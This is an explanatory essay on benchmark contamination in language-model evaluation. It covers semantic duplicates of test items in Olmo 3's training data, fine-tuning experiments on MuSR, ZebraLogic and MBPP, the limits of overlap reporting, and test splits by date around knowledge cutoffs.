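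Withheld words are easy to look up in a corpus. It is harder to find out whether a corpus contains the same problem as a test item in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its corpus:

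1. Embed all the data used after pretraining and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text.
2. For each test item, find the texts with the most similar embeddings in each of the corpus's five datasets.
3. Have a language model judge 100 of these matches per dataset.
4. Have a stronger model check the pairs that the first one flagged.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. They found none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.

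Developers usually remove test items from their training data by looking for shared strings of words or characters. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several of these methods and found that no single one removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates. All of them together removed 10.9% of those for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

The result for MBPP is convincing, since about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates and many of the exercises are very common, such as computing the volume of a sphere. The CodeForces figure is less certain because the 1,150 confirmed pairs are only about 0.5% of the 234,000 the search would have covered, so even a very low false-match rate could account for many of them. A manual check of 190 pairs from both benchmarks is too small to rule this out, although the second model should have caught some mistakes. The search also covered little of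 the pretraining data, and the first judge missed some real duplicates, both of which would make the figure too low.

The definition is also broad enough to include pairs with different problem statements but the same algorithm, which made up 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its duplicate is to find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both once each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a model that makes this conversion has arguably generalised.

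### Training on half a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half at random. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark for each of the three: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in percent.

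| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same logic, new story | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
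| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

Training a model on duplicates of only one half of MuSR raised its accuracy by 20 to 22 points on both halves. Fine-tuning on similar texts that weren't duplicates changed accuracy by less than 3 points. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

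Only MuSR fits this description well. Paraphrased puzzles barely helped on ZebraLogic, and semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by more than the MBPP score. Even for MuSR, the evidence that the gain doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective, so that benchmark might not show a modest improvement in reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their related benchmarks are imperfect.

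The training examples also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Accuracy on MuSR rose to 86% or 87% with these solutions, but only to about 82% with solutions by a weaker model. Some of the gain therefore came from learning how a better model solves such mysteries.

In a second experiment with fewer duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated this with 500 of the examples replaced by four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. They used four because they had estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. The duplicates raised accuracy on the other 125 mysteries from 51.0% to 62.4% for Olmo 3, from 59.0% to 68.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 63.3% to 74.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the Olmo gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse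 late in training. The duplication rate also comes from simple Python exercises, so the experiment doesn't show that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

### Why a new split doesn't help

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes Olmo 3 on MBPP and holds out every task about strings. The model's pretraining corpus contains equivalents of all these tasks, and splitting MBPP differently can't remove them from it. The divergence and classifier checks described earlier wouldn't reveal this, because they compare the test set only with the fine-tuning set. These two sets can differ greatly even when the pretraining data covers both.

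Deleting test items with known duplicates in the training data may not be enough. On MuSR, training on duplicates of some items made the other items easier too. If this happens during pretraining, a model's score on the remaining test items can still be higher than its performance on other kinds of reasoning problems would justify.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that a pretrained model's drop in performance may reflect how the test data differ from all its training data, including the pretraining data. This can even reverse the expected order of scores. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023), GPT-2 was trained to classify sentiment on one dataset but scored higher on another than on held-out examples from the first. The paper conjectures that the second dataset was closer to GPT-2's pretraining data,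 though noisier labels in the first could also explain the result. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* reports that studies testing pretrained models on supposedly new data often assume that the data differ from the pretraining data.

Test data that resembles the pretraining data is a problem only if the model will be used on less familiar data. If a company wants to process newspaper articles and the model has trained on many similar ones, it is fair for the held-out score to reflect that advantage. If the company wants to process internal documents unlike anything on the web, a test set of public documents will probably be too easy, however the researcher splits the data.

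### What outsiders can check

With an open corpus, anyone can search for test items, count the duplicates, and train a model with and without them. But searching only a sample of the corpus can miss a lot. If the full pretraining data contained ten equivalents of a particular MuSR mystery, a random 1% sample would include none of them about 90% of the time.

Most developers don't publish their corpus. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 models with results published before September 2024. Only nine came with enough information to judge how much of the test data was in the training data. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published overlap statistics and their method.

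Published statistics can also miss most of the overlap. For GPT-4, one of the five, OpenAI looked for matching strings of 50 characters. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied this method to their semantic duplicates, it found 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

Without the corpus or any statistics about it, researchers have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's output. They can give the model the beginning of a test item and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. They can also check whether it assigns high probabilities to unusual words in the test items, or a higher probability to the items in their published order than in other orders. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues warn that these methods rely on assumptions, for example about how often an item occurred in training, and that a developer can train a model not to reveal its data. The methods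 also test for memorised wording, so they are unlikely to detect a semantic duplicate.

A private test set prevents a model from training on the exact test items, but the pretraining corpus may still contain equivalent ones. For a closed model, nobody outside the company that built it can rule this out.

### Measuring what fine-tuning adds

A split can still show whether the benefit of fine-tuning extends beyond the fine-tuning examples if the researcher scores the model on the same test sets before and after fine-tuning. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 85% on a random test set and from 60% to 70% on a held-out cluster. Fine-tuning then added 25 points on familiar kinds of examples and 10 on the cluster. The model may have known something about both from pretraining, but it already had that knowledge before fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning can also help a model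 use what it already knew about the cluster.

*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) makes this comparison for small models fine-tuned on Italian medical tasks. Fine-tuning improved their results on six datasets they hadn't trained on, but considerably less than on their training datasets. A much larger model given only four examples in its prompt still did better overall.

Methods for building adversarial splits also work for pretrained models. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) adapts a language model to individual users and holds out whole clusters of them. It ranks each cluster by its distance from the others divided by one plus its size, so small, isolated clusters go into the test set first. The earlier results with frozen encoders show that pretraining doesn't make every held-out region easy.

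Pretraining can fill in much of what a split removes. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports an experiment on Adult Income, a dataset about people's earnings. A model trained on a deliberately unrepresentative part of the data had an AUC of 0.414, worse than guessing, compared with 0.809 for one trained on a representative part. Adding a language model's prior knowledge raised the first score to 0.745, which closed 84% of the gap. The scores alone don't show whether the language model knew general facts about income or had trained on this well-known dataset.

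### Data from after the cutoff

Splitting by date is the only kind of split that can keep test data out of pretraining as well as fine-tuning, because a model can't have trained on text that didn't exist yet. This works only if the test data are newer than everything the model trained on. The main split of *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological experiments, uses experiments published before 2021 for training and 334 published after 2021 for testing. Many language models have probably trained on papers about the test experiments too, so the benchmark has an extra test set of 19 experiments published after September 2025.

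Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, used the same idea to test models on repairing crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They compared success on bugs fixed before and after January 2025, the published knowledge cutoff of both models. A patch counts as equivalent if it has the same structure and logic as the developer's. The table gives average success rates in percent.

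| Model | Result | Fixed before the cutoff | Fixed after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crash resolved | 77.8 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Equivalent patch | 16.7 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Crash resolved | 67.9 | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Equivalent patch | 13.3 | 11.3 |

Both models did somewhat worse on the newer bugs. The gap of up to 25% that Huang and colleagues emphasise is relative. With ten attempts per bug, Gemini found an equivalent patch for 33.0% of the older bugs and 26.3% of the newer ones, a difference of 6.8 points. The percentages imply 218 older and 316 newer bugs, so the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. The difference could be due to chance or to the newer bugs being harder.

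The drop can be much larger when a task depends on knowing recent facts. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether language models can tell real references from invented ones. The false-positive rate of four of the nine models rose by 35 to 62 percentage points on papers from 2024 and 2025. A drop after the cutoff may therefore mean that the model lacks recent knowledge, and does not prove that it memorised the older test items.

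The absence of a drop after the cutoff doesn't prove that a model hasn't trained on the older material either. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of questions drawn from the same mathematics and physics papers. On multi-step problems that a language model wrote from the papers' theorems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher for papers from after their cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions made from the papers' abstracts, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for the newer papers. Three other models showed drops of 3.5 to 5.3 points on a separate set of abstracts. The models may well have trained on the older papers in both cases, but scores dropped only on the questions that kept the original wording.

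A split by date also requires knowing when the training data ends. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), the actual cutoff often differs considerably from the release date, and many models have several partial cutoffs from different stages of training. Some developers publish no cutoff. The safest choice is to test on data from after the model's release, because the cutoff can't be later than that, and to turn off web search during the test.

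Such data can also show what further training adds. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continues the pretraining of six small models on newer web pages, then tests them on questions based on pages published after all of the training pages. Five of the six models improved, and the average F1 score of all six rose by 0.028. The newer training pages could not have contained the answers, so the gain must have come from something more general than recall.
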